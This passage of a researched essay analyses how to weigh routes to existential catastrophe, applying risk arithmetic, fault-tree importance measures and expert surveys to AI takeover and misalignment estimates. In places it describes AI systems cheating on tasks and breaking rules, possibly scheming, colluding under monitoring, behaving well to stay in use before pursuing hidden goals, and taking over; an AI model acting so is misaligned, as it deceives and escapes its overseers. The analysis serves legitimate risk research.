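Elga and colleagues then tested whether people find these answers. In November 2023 they recruited 1,199 Americans online and analyzed the answers of the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Participants played the executive director of an organization that reduces existential risk, and each worked through six problems from a set of 120. Each problem gave the probabilities of three independent disasters and how much spending would reduce each one, and participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among the three disasters.

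People spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same. The best allocations had a mean entropy of 0.83, and the participants' had a mean of 1.03. Some of the difference might come from averaging, if people who each concentrated on a different risk look even-handed as a group. (The statistical test compares problems rather than people, which suggests that the entropies come from average allocations.)

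Elga and colleagues fitted a formula to participants' choices in which spending on a risk rises with its addressability and falls with the baseline chance of surviving it. Participants gave addressability about four fifths of the weight that the best allocations required, but gave baseline survival only about a quarter. They understood that money should go where it reduces a risk most, but largely missed that cutting a large risk by one percentage point is worth more than cutting a small one by the same amount. They weren't simply trying to maximize the sum of their separate chances of survival, because then they would have spent everything on the most addressable risk.

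People may only have found the ratio hard to calculate. A second experiment, in January 2024, gave the same 120 problems to new participants and described spending as raising the chance of avoiding each disaster. One version, with 797 people in the analysis, also gave the chance of avoiding each disaster if the whole budget were spent on preventing it. Another, with 492, added the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is nearly the answer. The analyses of both experiments included 2,072 people in total.

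Neither new version improved participants' allocations. Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made little difference, but some of their figures suggest that it made the allocations slightly worse. The correlation between participants' allocations and the best ones was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.52 in both new versions, and the weight on baseline survival fell by more than half. One of their tests found a difference of exactly zero between the average allocations, but this isn't evidence either way, because the three shares add up to 100% in every problem and so their average can't change. The version with multiplying factors also confused people. About 59% failed its attention check, compared with roughly a third in the others, and those who passed did no better.

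*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) seems to have found the opposite mistake in nine earlier experiments with 3,653 people. Participants needed two independent events to happen in order to succeed. If the events have chances of 20% and 40%, raising the first to 35% is exactly as good as raising the second to 70%, since both give a 14% chance of success. People preferred to improve the less likely event, even when they could instead raise the other by 34 points, which was slightly better. Managers showed the same bias in a business scenario without numbers.

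The two findings are compatible if people lean moderately toward the worst risk whatever the figures are. They would then favor it too much when two improvements are equally good, and too little when the best plan puts most of the money on one risk. The format may also matter, because Lewis and colleagues asked people to compare improvements, whereas people dividing a budget are tempted to give every project something.

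Elga and colleagues suggest presenting complete budgets, each labeled with its effect on total risk, instead of presenting projects one by one. The evidence from Lewis and colleagues is mostly encouraging. The bias toward the less likely event persisted when they displayed the overall chance of success for a single improvement, but they didn't find it when people chose between two complete gambles, which is more like choosing between whole budgets. Nobody has run either experiment on the officials and foundations that make such decisions about existential risk, though Elga and colleagues recommend it.

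### When the effect is small

The 120 problems used survival chances between 1% and 99%, so in many of them humanity was very unlikely to survive. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo noted that the disasters in one example had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. Grilo believes the real chance of surviving the near future is close to 100%. If every risk is 10% or less, the combined gain from small cuts in separate risks is close to the sum of the individual gains, and money should go wherever it reduces risk by the most percentage points.

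Elga replied with a calculation for two risks. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one and a 99% chance of surviving the other, a small cut in the larger risk gains 10% more than an equal cut in the smaller. If the first chance is 80% instead, it gains about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when every survival probability is above 90%. He added that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, similarly observes in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020) that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are very close to zero.

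Grilo's objection limits the odds result but does not refute it. No single route can be more likely than catastrophe overall, so for someone who puts total risk at 20%, cutting the largest route's probability by one percentage point is worth at most 1.25 times as much as cutting any other's by the same amount. In the opening example, where total risk is 91%, it is worth nine times as much. The result therefore matters most to the people who are most pessimistic about AI, who are the most likely to say that blocking one route is pointless.

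Comparing gains in this way also assumes that all the catastrophes are equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes this assumption as typically warranted. But if one route ends in extinction and another in a comfortable but permanent loss of control, the assumption is doubtful for AI. Blocking the route to extinction would then help even in futures where the milder catastrophe still happens.

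### Funding routes in proportion to their size

The model by Elga and colleagues assumes linear returns, meaning that the last million dollars spent on a risk reduces it by as many percentage points as the first. They call this unrealistic in most cases, because people usually do the easiest work first. When returns diminish, spreading money more widely than their rule recommends works better. Participants in the experiments may have spread their money out of a habit from ordinary life, where it often works, although the problems stated plainly that returns were constant.

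Ord's proposal in *The Precipice* spreads money much more widely. If risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, he thinks the world should fund work on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. Ord gives no argument for this principle, but in an endnote he credits it to Cotton-Barratt, whose article states it as a conjecture. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on the book, asks whether work on existential risks has diminishing returns.

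The principle does follow from one reasonable definition of equal tractability, under which spending 1% more on any route removes the same fraction of its remaining probability. An extra dollar is a smaller percentage increase for a route that already has more money, so the dollar's benefit is proportional to the gain from fully blocking the route divided by current spending on it. In the best portfolio, this ratio is the same for every route, because otherwise moving a dollar from one route to another would help. Spending on each route must therefore be proportional to the gain from blocking it.

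Ord's principle is correct if a route's contribution to total risk means the gain from blocking it, but wrong for large risks if it means the route's probability. For example, routes with probabilities of 90% and 10% should receive money in a ratio of 81 to 1, not 9 to 1. For routes at 10% and 1%, the ratio is 11 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, so using probabilities does little harm.

The proof also shows that the relevant probabilities are those that remain once the money is well spent. These may be quite different from today's, since a route's probability may be low because of what is already being spent on it. Suppose two routes have probabilities of 10% and 1%, each receives $10 million, and doubling the money on either would halve its probability. Total risk is 10.9%. Dividing the $20 million in proportion to today's probabilities would give the smaller route less than $2 million, raising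 its probability to 5.5% and leaving total risk almost unchanged at 10.7%. The best division is close to $15 million for the larger route and $5 million for the smaller, which lowers total risk to about 8.5%.

### When a smaller route deserves the next dollar

Routes also differ in how well they respond to work. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a fairly well-understood engineering and regulatory problem, whereas researchers still disagree about what would make a very capable AI system safe. A smaller route can deserve the next dollar if the dollar achieves enough there. How much is enough depends on the sizes of both routes:

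| Larger route | Smaller route | Points off the smaller route needed to match one point off the larger | Advantage needed in the fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 81 times |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 9 times |
| 30% | 10% | 1.3 | 3.9 times |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 | 11 times |

The third column is the chance of surviving the smaller route divided by the chance of surviving the larger one. The fourth is the ratio of their odds. Claims about tractability are easy to misjudge when they don't state their unit. If the risk from misuse is 10% and the risk from misalignment is 30%, a project that eliminates a tenth of the misuse risk and one that eliminates a thirtieth of the misalignment risk each remove one percentage point. The alignment project raises the overall chance of survival slightly more, even though eliminating a tenth sounds more effective.

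For example, suppose a funder can spend $100 million either on alignment research that would cut the risk of catastrophe from misalignment by one percentage point, or on biological security that would cut the risk from misuse from 10% to 8%. If the misalignment risk is 30%, the alignment research raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.9 points and the security work raises it by 1.4, so the money should go to the smaller route. If the misalignment risk is 90%, the alignment research still adds 0.9 points, but the security work adds only 0.2, because misalignment would still have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe even where the security work prevented misuse.

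Ord's advice that individuals and small groups put their efforts into a single risk fits the arithmetic. One person's work is too small to change the ratios in the table, so the best route for them to work on will almost certainly stay the same throughout. The ratios do change as the world's combined work succeeds. If alignment research reduced the risk from misalignment from 90% to 30%, the same security work would gain seven times as much as before.

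## How to turn a published share of risk into a gain

The gain formula requires each route's standalone probability, which people rarely publish. An expert is more likely to say that AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and that misalignment accounts for three quarters of it. On those figures, blocking misalignment would remove at most 30 percentage points of risk (three quarters of 40), unless the work also makes other routes less likely. The real gain may be much smaller.

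### Three measures of a route's size

The standalone probability of misalignment is one measure of how much danger comes from it. There are at least two other reasonable ones:

- Its route share is the fraction of catastrophes that people would credit to misalignment, given that a catastrophe occurs.
- Its removal fraction is the gain from blocking misalignment, divided by total risk before the block.

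If misalignment and misuse are independent and each has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, these three numbers are 90%, 50% and 9%.

A share on its own doesn't determine the removal fraction. The table compares two pairs of equal, independent routes, A and B:

| Chance of each route | Only A | Only B | Both | Total risk | Share of A | Removal fraction of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 19% | 50% | 47% |
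| 90% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 99% | 50% | 9% |

Blocking A prevents catastrophe only in the cases under "only A", so it lowers the risk by 9 points in both rows. That is nearly half of the 19% risk in the first row but only an eleventh of the 99% risk in the second. Multiplying A's share by the total risk gives 9.5 points in the first row, which is close, but 49.5 points in the second, which is more than five times the true gain.

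Unlike shares, removal fractions don't always add up to 100%. In the second row they add up to 18%, because the other 82% of the risk disappears only if people block both routes.

### The conversion formula

Calculating a route's share requires a rule for counting cases in which both routes would have caused catastrophe. The table splits those cases evenly between the routes. Another rule assigns each case to the route that would cause catastrophe first. People who publish breakdowns seldom say which rule they used.

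Engineers investigating accidents often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) distinguish between asking what can go wrong, the usual purpose of a fault tree, and asking why something has gone wrong. A route's share of risk concerns the second question. To find the gain from blocking that route, one also has to ask what would have happened without it.

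The residual risk supplies that answer. Among the catastrophes credited to a route, it is the fraction that another route would have caused anyway. This gives:

gain = probability credited to the route × (1 − residual risk)

Dividing both sides by total risk gives:

removal fraction = route share × (1 − residual risk)

The gain from blocking a route is its full share of the risk if the residual risk is zero, and nothing if the residual risk is one, however large the share. Under strict overdetermination, the residual risk is one for every route.

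The residual risk has to cover the same catastrophes as the share. Here are three ways to credit the joint cases when both routes have a 90% chance:

| Who gets the joint cases | Probability credited to A | Residual risk for A | Gain from blocking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets all of them | 90% | 0.90 | 9 points |
| Each route gets half | 49.5% | 0.82 | 9 points |
| B gets all of them | 9% | 0 | 9 points |

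The gain is the same in every row because how people assign credit can't affect what a block achieves. In the middle row, using B's 90% chance of causing catastrophe as the residual risk would understate the gain, putting it at about 5 points. The even split has already given half of the joint cases to B, so using 0.9 discounts for some of the overlap twice.

### Paul Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a research organization, and previously led alignment work at OpenAI. In 2023 he estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He divided this into three exclusive categories:

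- 22% for an AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human values, or care much about helping people, govern the world.
- 9% for most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.
- 15% for other irreversible failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy.

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points of total risk in Christiano's breakdown, or 48%. The breakdown doesn't give the risk that would remain if takeover were blocked, so the gain has to be calculated from an assumption. The simplest is that worlds where a takeover was blocked would fail as often as worlds that never faced one. Christiano expects no takeover in 78% of cases, and 24 of those 78 fail through the other two categories of risk, or 31%. Blocking takeover would then gain 22 × (1 − 0.31), or about 15 points. Total risk would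 fall from 46% to 31%, a removal fraction of 33%.

This assumption can badly understate the gain. If routes A and B are independent, each has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, and the worlds where both would do so are split evenly between them, then blocking A lowers the risk by 9 points, but the assumption gives a gain of about 1 point. Out of 100 worlds, 50.5 are not credited to A, and B ruins 49.5 of those, so B appears 98% likely to cause catastrophe instead of 90%. This estimate is too high because it leaves out the worlds credited to A, which include most of the worlds where B would not cause catastrophe.

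The simple assumption is correct for independent routes if takeover gets the credit in every case where another route would also have caused catastrophe. Other rules imply a larger gain:

| Who gets the overlapping cases | Residual risk | Gain | Removal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover gets all of them | 31% | 15 points | 33% |
| Whichever route comes first | 16% | 19 points | 40% |
| The other routes get all of them | 0% | 22 points | 48% |

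The middle row assumes that the routes are dangerous over the same period and keep the same relative sizes throughout. Takeover then accounts for 48% of the total hazard, a logarithmic measure of risk that can be added across independent routes. Removing that share raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 54% to about 73%.

Christiano's wording fits the top row best, because he describes the 9% as a risk of extinction on top of takeover. But 7 of the 22 points for takeover are for a later one, in which the AI that people build doesn't take over but builds smarter AI that eventually does. A war in the first few years could easily come before that. The best reading is probably a gain of 15 to 19 points. If routes share causes, so that worlds prone to takeover are also unusually prone to war, the gain could be below 15.

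The later takeovers also affect what counts as blocking the route. Suppose alignment research prevents takeovers by the AI systems that humans build, which account for the other 15 points, but not takeovers by the systems that those AIs build. If the rescued worlds fail at the same rate as the rest, now 31 in 85, the gain is only about 9.5 points.

The gain also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Christiano put the chance of most humans dying within the ten years at 20%, with takeover responsible for 11 points and other causes for 9. By this measure takeover's share rises to 55%. Most humans die in 9 of every 78 cases without a takeover, or 11.5%. If that rate also applied where a takeover was blocked, blocking takeover would cut the risk of mass death from 20% to 11.5%, a gain of 8.5 points. Most people survive half of Christiano's takeovers, and in some of those worlds preventing the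 takeover would leave them to die in a war instead. The conversion formula leaves out these deaths, so it gives a slightly higher gain of 9.7 points.

### How precise the estimate is

Christiano called these numbers best guesses and said readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

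The difference between a gain of 15 points and one of 16 is therefore not worth arguing over. But blocking takeover gains a good deal even if the estimates are far off. If the other routes still ruin 31% of worlds without a takeover, halving Christiano's takeover estimate gives a gain of about 8 points, and doubling it gives about 30. The gain would be close to zero only if a takeover were very unlikely or if nearly every world saved from one would be lost anyway, and Christiano's numbers don't support either.

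His estimates of takeover risk have since become more urgent. In September 2026, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He again said that the numbers were his beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. Two months later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of a takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. At a lecture in Toronto the week before the interview, he had compared the risk on the fastest path to a coin flip, as Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (2026).

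He seems to mean much the same event as in 2023. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him describing a takeover as AI systems being in charge the way humans are today, with a person who wanted to stop them as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. But the new figures can't replace the 22%, because they cover fixed periods of one and three years, while the old estimate had no calendar deadline. There are also no matching estimates for war or other failures, so nobody can calculate a new share or removal fraction from these figures. A 10% risk of takeover in the next year does mean that blocking takeover could gain at most 10 percentage points in that year.

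### The same measures in nuclear safety

To decide which parts of a reactor to improve first, nuclear engineers start with a fault tree whose "top event" is a disaster such as damage to the reactor core. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of component failures that will cause the top event if they all occur. When any one of several routes is enough to cause catastrophe, each route is a minimal cut set by itself.

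Engineers then use importance measures to rank the parts. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give formulas for the main ones, which produce these values for two equal, independent routes:

| Measure | Definition, with routes in place of parts | Both routes at 10% | Both routes at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Total risk if the route were certain, minus total risk if it were impossible | 90 points | 10 points |
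| Improvement potential | Fall in total risk if the route became impossible | 9 points | 9 points |
| Criticality importance | Improvement potential divided by total risk | 47% | 9% |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | Chance that a cut set containing the route has occurred, given a catastrophe | 53% | 91% |
| Risk reduction worth | Total risk divided by the risk that remains if the route became impossible | 1.9 | 1.1 |

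Improvement potential is the gain from blocking a route, and criticality importance is the removal fraction. Birnbaum importance ignores the route's own probability, which Haugen and Rausand note may be a weakness. A route with almost no chance of causing catastrophe can have high Birnbaum importance if the other routes are also unlikely, even though blocking it would gain almost nothing.

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) introduced risk reduction worth in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to measure how much a safety feature could further reduce risk. It can be a ratio, as in the table, or a difference, which equals the gain. On the 15-point estimate for Christiano's breakdown, total risk is about 1.5 times what it would be without takeover, so takeover's risk reduction worth is about 1.5 as a ratio.

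Rausand warns that the literature doesn't always define these measures consistently, and Fussell–Vesely importance is an example. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines it as the relative reduction in risk when an event's probability falls to zero, which is the removal fraction. Each of two 90% routes has an importance of 9% by that definition but 91% by the one in the table, because the table's definition also counts cases in which the other route alone would have caused the catastrophe.

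The choice of definition hardly matters if failures are rare. If two parts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident, both definitions give each part a share of almost exactly 50%. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, show that the definitions give different results when probabilities are high enough for overlaps to matter. They recommend the removal fraction, which they call fractional contribution, for setting priorities, because fixing a part doesn't prevent accidents that other failures would have caused anyway.

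Bäckström and colleagues also note that the two definitions agree if the events are mutually exclusive. In the sense that matters here, events are mutually exclusive only if one couldn't have happened in place of the other. Christiano's categories don't overlap, because each ruined future goes into a single category, but a world that AI takes over might have had a devastating war if the takeover had failed. His shares therefore may not be removal fractions.

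Risk achievement worth doesn't help in choosing between routes. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* lists it alongside Fussell–Vesely importance as the measures that regulators commonly use. Risk achievement worth shows how much total risk would rise if a part were certain to fail, which is useful for finding the parts of a reactor that most need to stay reliable. But if any route to AI catastrophe were certain, total risk would be 100%, so every route gets the same score.

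### Applying fault-tree methods to AI

Finding the numbers for AI is much harder than putting them into these formulas. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask how far methods from nuclear safety and other fields could help. They focused on catastrophic misuse, particularly cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI.

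Jackson and colleagues trace the nuclear approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The approach works best when engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail, so it is a poor fit for AI systems that people use for many purposes, that make decisions in ways that are hard to inspect, and that can produce errors that are hard to notice. They found no consensus on whether fault trees or some other structure best suits each kind of AI risk.

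They also say that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. But modeling such links takes many more estimates, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others, can include these links, but experts struggle to supply the numbers they need, so a more detailed model can look more accurate while relying on more guesses.

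Models also cover only the scenarios their builders thought to include, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many estimates may be lower bounds on total risk. But omitting a scenario inflates the estimated gain from blocking a route, because the estimate leaves out some of the risk that would remain. Suppose Christiano's breakdown left out an independent route with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe. Including it would raise total risk from 46% to 57%, but it would lower the gain from blocking takeover from about 15 percentage points to 12, and the removal fraction from 33% to 21%.

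An estimate like this can still help people choose between routes, since omitting an independent route doesn't change how the gains from blocking the others compare. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which interventions are most valuable. They suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions and treating a shared answer as evidence. Engineers in some other fields have stronger evidence. Flood models, for instance, can be checked against records of past floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model's predictions against.

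## What published estimates imply for work on misalignment

Answers to whether misalignment is the dominant route depend at least as much on how the question is worded as on who is asked. Many people have published a total for AI risk, but few have divided it between routes. The totals also vary widely. *We made a map of the doom debate* contrasts the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, with Yampolskiy, whose figure is above 99.99%. It also reports disagreement about whether the worst threat is AI takeover, concentration of power, gradual disempowerment or biological weapons.

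### Misalignment among other AI risks

The largest recent comparison of AI risks places misalignment near the top, but not first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing everyone else's ratings and reasons. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to September 2030.

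The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and organizations carry on as they are. They gave 21.5% to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% to weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% to the concentration of power. With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, their estimate for misalignment fell to 9%. When the experts named the three risks that worried them most, misalignment was not among the five most common choices.

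None of these figures is a probability of existential catastrophe. The experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A misaligned system that caused a very expensive crash would qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths gave estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

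The figures can't be used to calculate misalignment's route share either, because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm by misaligned systems as well as by malicious people, so it includes some misalignment risk. Competition between developers, which the experts put at 16.6%, mostly makes other risks worse. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk varies from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they warn readers not to infer it from the separate figures.

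Without an estimate of the total risk, the 17% estimate for misalignment doesn't determine how much blocking it would help. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and the rest at least 5%. By a rough calculation, if all 24 were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most about 6%, and blocking misalignment would raise it by little more than one percentage point. If catastrophes from misalignment never overlapped with any others, blocking it would raise that chance by the full 17 points.

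The ranking of routes also changes with the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected this to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An AI takeover isn't on that list, but the most common causes of smaller disasters aren't always the likeliest causes of the largest ones. Road accidents kill far more people than wars in most years, for example, without being the likelier way for civilization to end. Takeover's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that it is an unlikely cause of a much larger disaster.

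### A catastrophe with no single cause

Some people doubt that any one route will deserve most of the blame. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a July essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, sorts bad outcomes into five families: misuse, misalignment, concentration of power among a few people, a global shift toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. The author guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes very badly, the result will be a hot mess.

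The essay sketches one route to catastrophe. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies save it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret program. Each side fears the other, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

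The author is relatively optimistic about misalignment because of how current models fail. They cheat on tasks, misread instructions and break rules that any user would have wanted them to keep, but these failures usually relate to the task. The models generally don't pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that remains true, developers can use one AI system to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. The author accepts that more capable models might start to scheme, and that even the milder kind of misalignment could do great harm if it grows as AI systems help build their successors.

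The essay gives no percentages. If "hot mess" accounts for more than half of bad outcomes, misalignment's share must be below half. But misalignment also contributes to the hot mess. In the essay's sketch, misaligned models act in the outside world without permission, which helps outsiders learn how powerful the secret models have become, and that knowledge feeds the arms race. Better alignment might therefore prevent some catastrophes that nobody would attribute to misalignment, so its benefit could be larger than misalignment's share suggests. The essay lists technical safety first among the measures that would help in most scenarios.

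Leaders of AI safety organizations seem to have moved a little in the same direction. In a recent survey at a summit for them, respondents leaned slightly toward putting fewer resources into preventing a misaligned takeover, and attendees broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI, such as permanent authoritarian rule, deserve far more attention than they get. The lean came almost entirely from those who expect AGI to take longer. It is also a view about where additional money should go, so someone can think misalignment is the largest route to catastrophe and still want to spend more on a neglected one.

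### AI compared with every other danger

The best-known figures on existential risk come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. On these estimates, misalignment makes up 60% of total existential risk. The other 40% is mostly engineered pandemics and other dangers outside AI, so this share doesn't show how misalignment compares with AI misuse or an AI-assisted dictatorship.

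It isn't even clear that the 1 in 10 covers only misalignment. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five things that "unaligned AI" might include:

- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want.
- AI systems that are trying to, but make catastrophic mistakes.
- AI systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator.
- AI systems that follow the values people think they have, but not the ones they would hold after reflection.
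- AI systems that do their intended job but have dangerous side effects, for instance by destabilizing nuclear deterrence.

Ord writes mostly about the first, and describes deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as "other threats". His estimate may leave them out or include them, or he may have considered them too small to matter.

If misalignment accounts for all of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI risk, blocking it would lower total risk from about 17% to about 7%, a gain of nearly 10 percentage points. If it accounts for only half, the gain is just under 5 points. Ord also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the AI estimate is off by that much, and all of that risk is misalignment, the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 28 points. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even a factor of three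 is surprisingly precise for a subject like this.

The closest current equivalent to Ord's comparison is a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and members of the public, conducted in May and June 2026. It asked how likely it was that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would be dead by the end of it. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. In a scenario of slow progress, the AI figure was 2%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the danger to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

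If progress is rapid, the 2026 experts' estimate is close to Ord's. The two estimates measure different things, though, because humanity could recover from mass death, and could permanently lose control without many people dying. The same experts gave roughly a 25% chance that rapid progress would help turn two of the world's eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040. That outcome would count toward the 10% only if a tenth of humanity died.

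Like Ord's estimate, this one compares AI with everything else, so misalignment's share is at most two thirds. Some of the experts' reasons suggest that even AI's share overstates what blocking AI risk would achieve. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. If AI plays a part in a war that would have happened anyway, the war counts toward AI's share, but removing the AI wouldn't prevent it.

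### The survey that asked about shares

For an answer to the question itself, one has to go back to 2021. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide 100% between possible explanations. Seventy-five replied. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the options:

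- Superintelligence: AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and one or a few systems with badly tested goals take over.
- Influence-seeking: many AI systems behave well because that keeps them in use, then pursue their real goals when something weakens human control.
- Pursuit of the wrong measures: AI systems run more and more of society and optimize what is easy to count, such as reported crime, while what people actually care about falls apart.
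- War: countries fight each other because of AI, for example to stop a rival from getting it first.
- Misuse: terrorists, dictators or very rich people use AI to do something terrible.
- Any other scenario.

No scenario came out clearly ahead. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett count the first three as misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the median respondent's total for those three was 50%. (Adding the three separate medians would give 37.5% at most. Medians don't add up in the way averages do, because a different person can be in the middle on each question.)

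Respondents disagreed widely, which these medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. About three quarters of the respondents gave some scenario 5% or less, and half of them did so for at least two. Someone who gives war 70% can give misalignment at most 30%, while someone who gives the superintelligence scenario 70% must give misalignment at least 70%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

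*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that respondents tended slightly to worry most about their own subject. Those who worked on policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers gave more to AI systems that pursue the wrong thing, with a difference of something like 15% against 10%. This may reflect expertise, or people may go into the field that already worries them. Either way, a survey with a different mix of professions would have produced a different share.

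The survey has other weaknesses:

- Everyone invited already worked on AI safety or governance, and 60 of the 135 didn't reply.
- The scenarios weren't cleanly exclusive. An AI-related war might give misaligned systems the chance to take over, for example, and respondents had to decide where to put it.
- Clarke, Carlier and Schuett defined a catastrophe as due to AI if different decisions about AI could have avoided it. Strictly, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if somebody had built one. They meant to include such cases, but admitted that the instructions hadn't made this clear.
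- They published only a shortened version of the results and said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

The survey is also more than five years old. Respondents' views were already changing, with 69% saying they thought the superintelligence scenario was less likely than when they entered the field. They answered before ChatGPT existed and long before AI systems could work unsupervised for hours. The big expert studies of 2026 cover more people and more recent AI, but they only partly replace the survey because they don't ask respondents to divide the probability of an existential catastrophe among different scenarios.

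A few forecasters have given a larger share. In 2022, one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrived by 2070, and the chance of one from a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25%. A reader noticed that these figures can't be compared directly, because the 38% assumes that AGI arrives and the 25% doesn't. The group put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at 81%, so the chance of takeover given such AI is about 31%, and takeover's share of the risk is about 82%. Without this correction, the share would be about two thirds. The corrected share is still approximate because the two dates differ.

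### The argument that misalignment is nearly all of the risk

*P(doom|AGI) is high*, a post from May 2023, goes further than any of these surveys. Its author puts the chance of doom at about 90% if anyone builds AGI, and writes that "all the doom flows through the tiniest crack of imperfect alignment". The reasoning goes like this:

1. Alignment has several unsolved parts, and a method that helps with one or two of them leaves the rest unsolved.
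2. Today's AI systems seem fairly safe only because they are weaker than people. A model that someone can trick into giving out a recipe for napalm would be far more dangerous if it could make the napalm.
3. Once AI is much more capable than people, it will find any loophole that remains, so alignment would have to be almost perfect.
4. Using AI to do the alignment research doesn't help, because the first AI in the chain already has to be aligned well enough to trust.
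5. So the default outcome is doom, and someone who expects survival ought to explain why.

On this view, the other routes hardly need separate estimates, because if imperfectly aligned AI destroys everyone, it matters little what terrorists or governments would have done with it. The author attributes nearly all of the remaining 10% to exotic possibilities, such as the world being a simulation, and recommends a worldwide moratorium on AGI instead of relying on alignment research to succeed in time.

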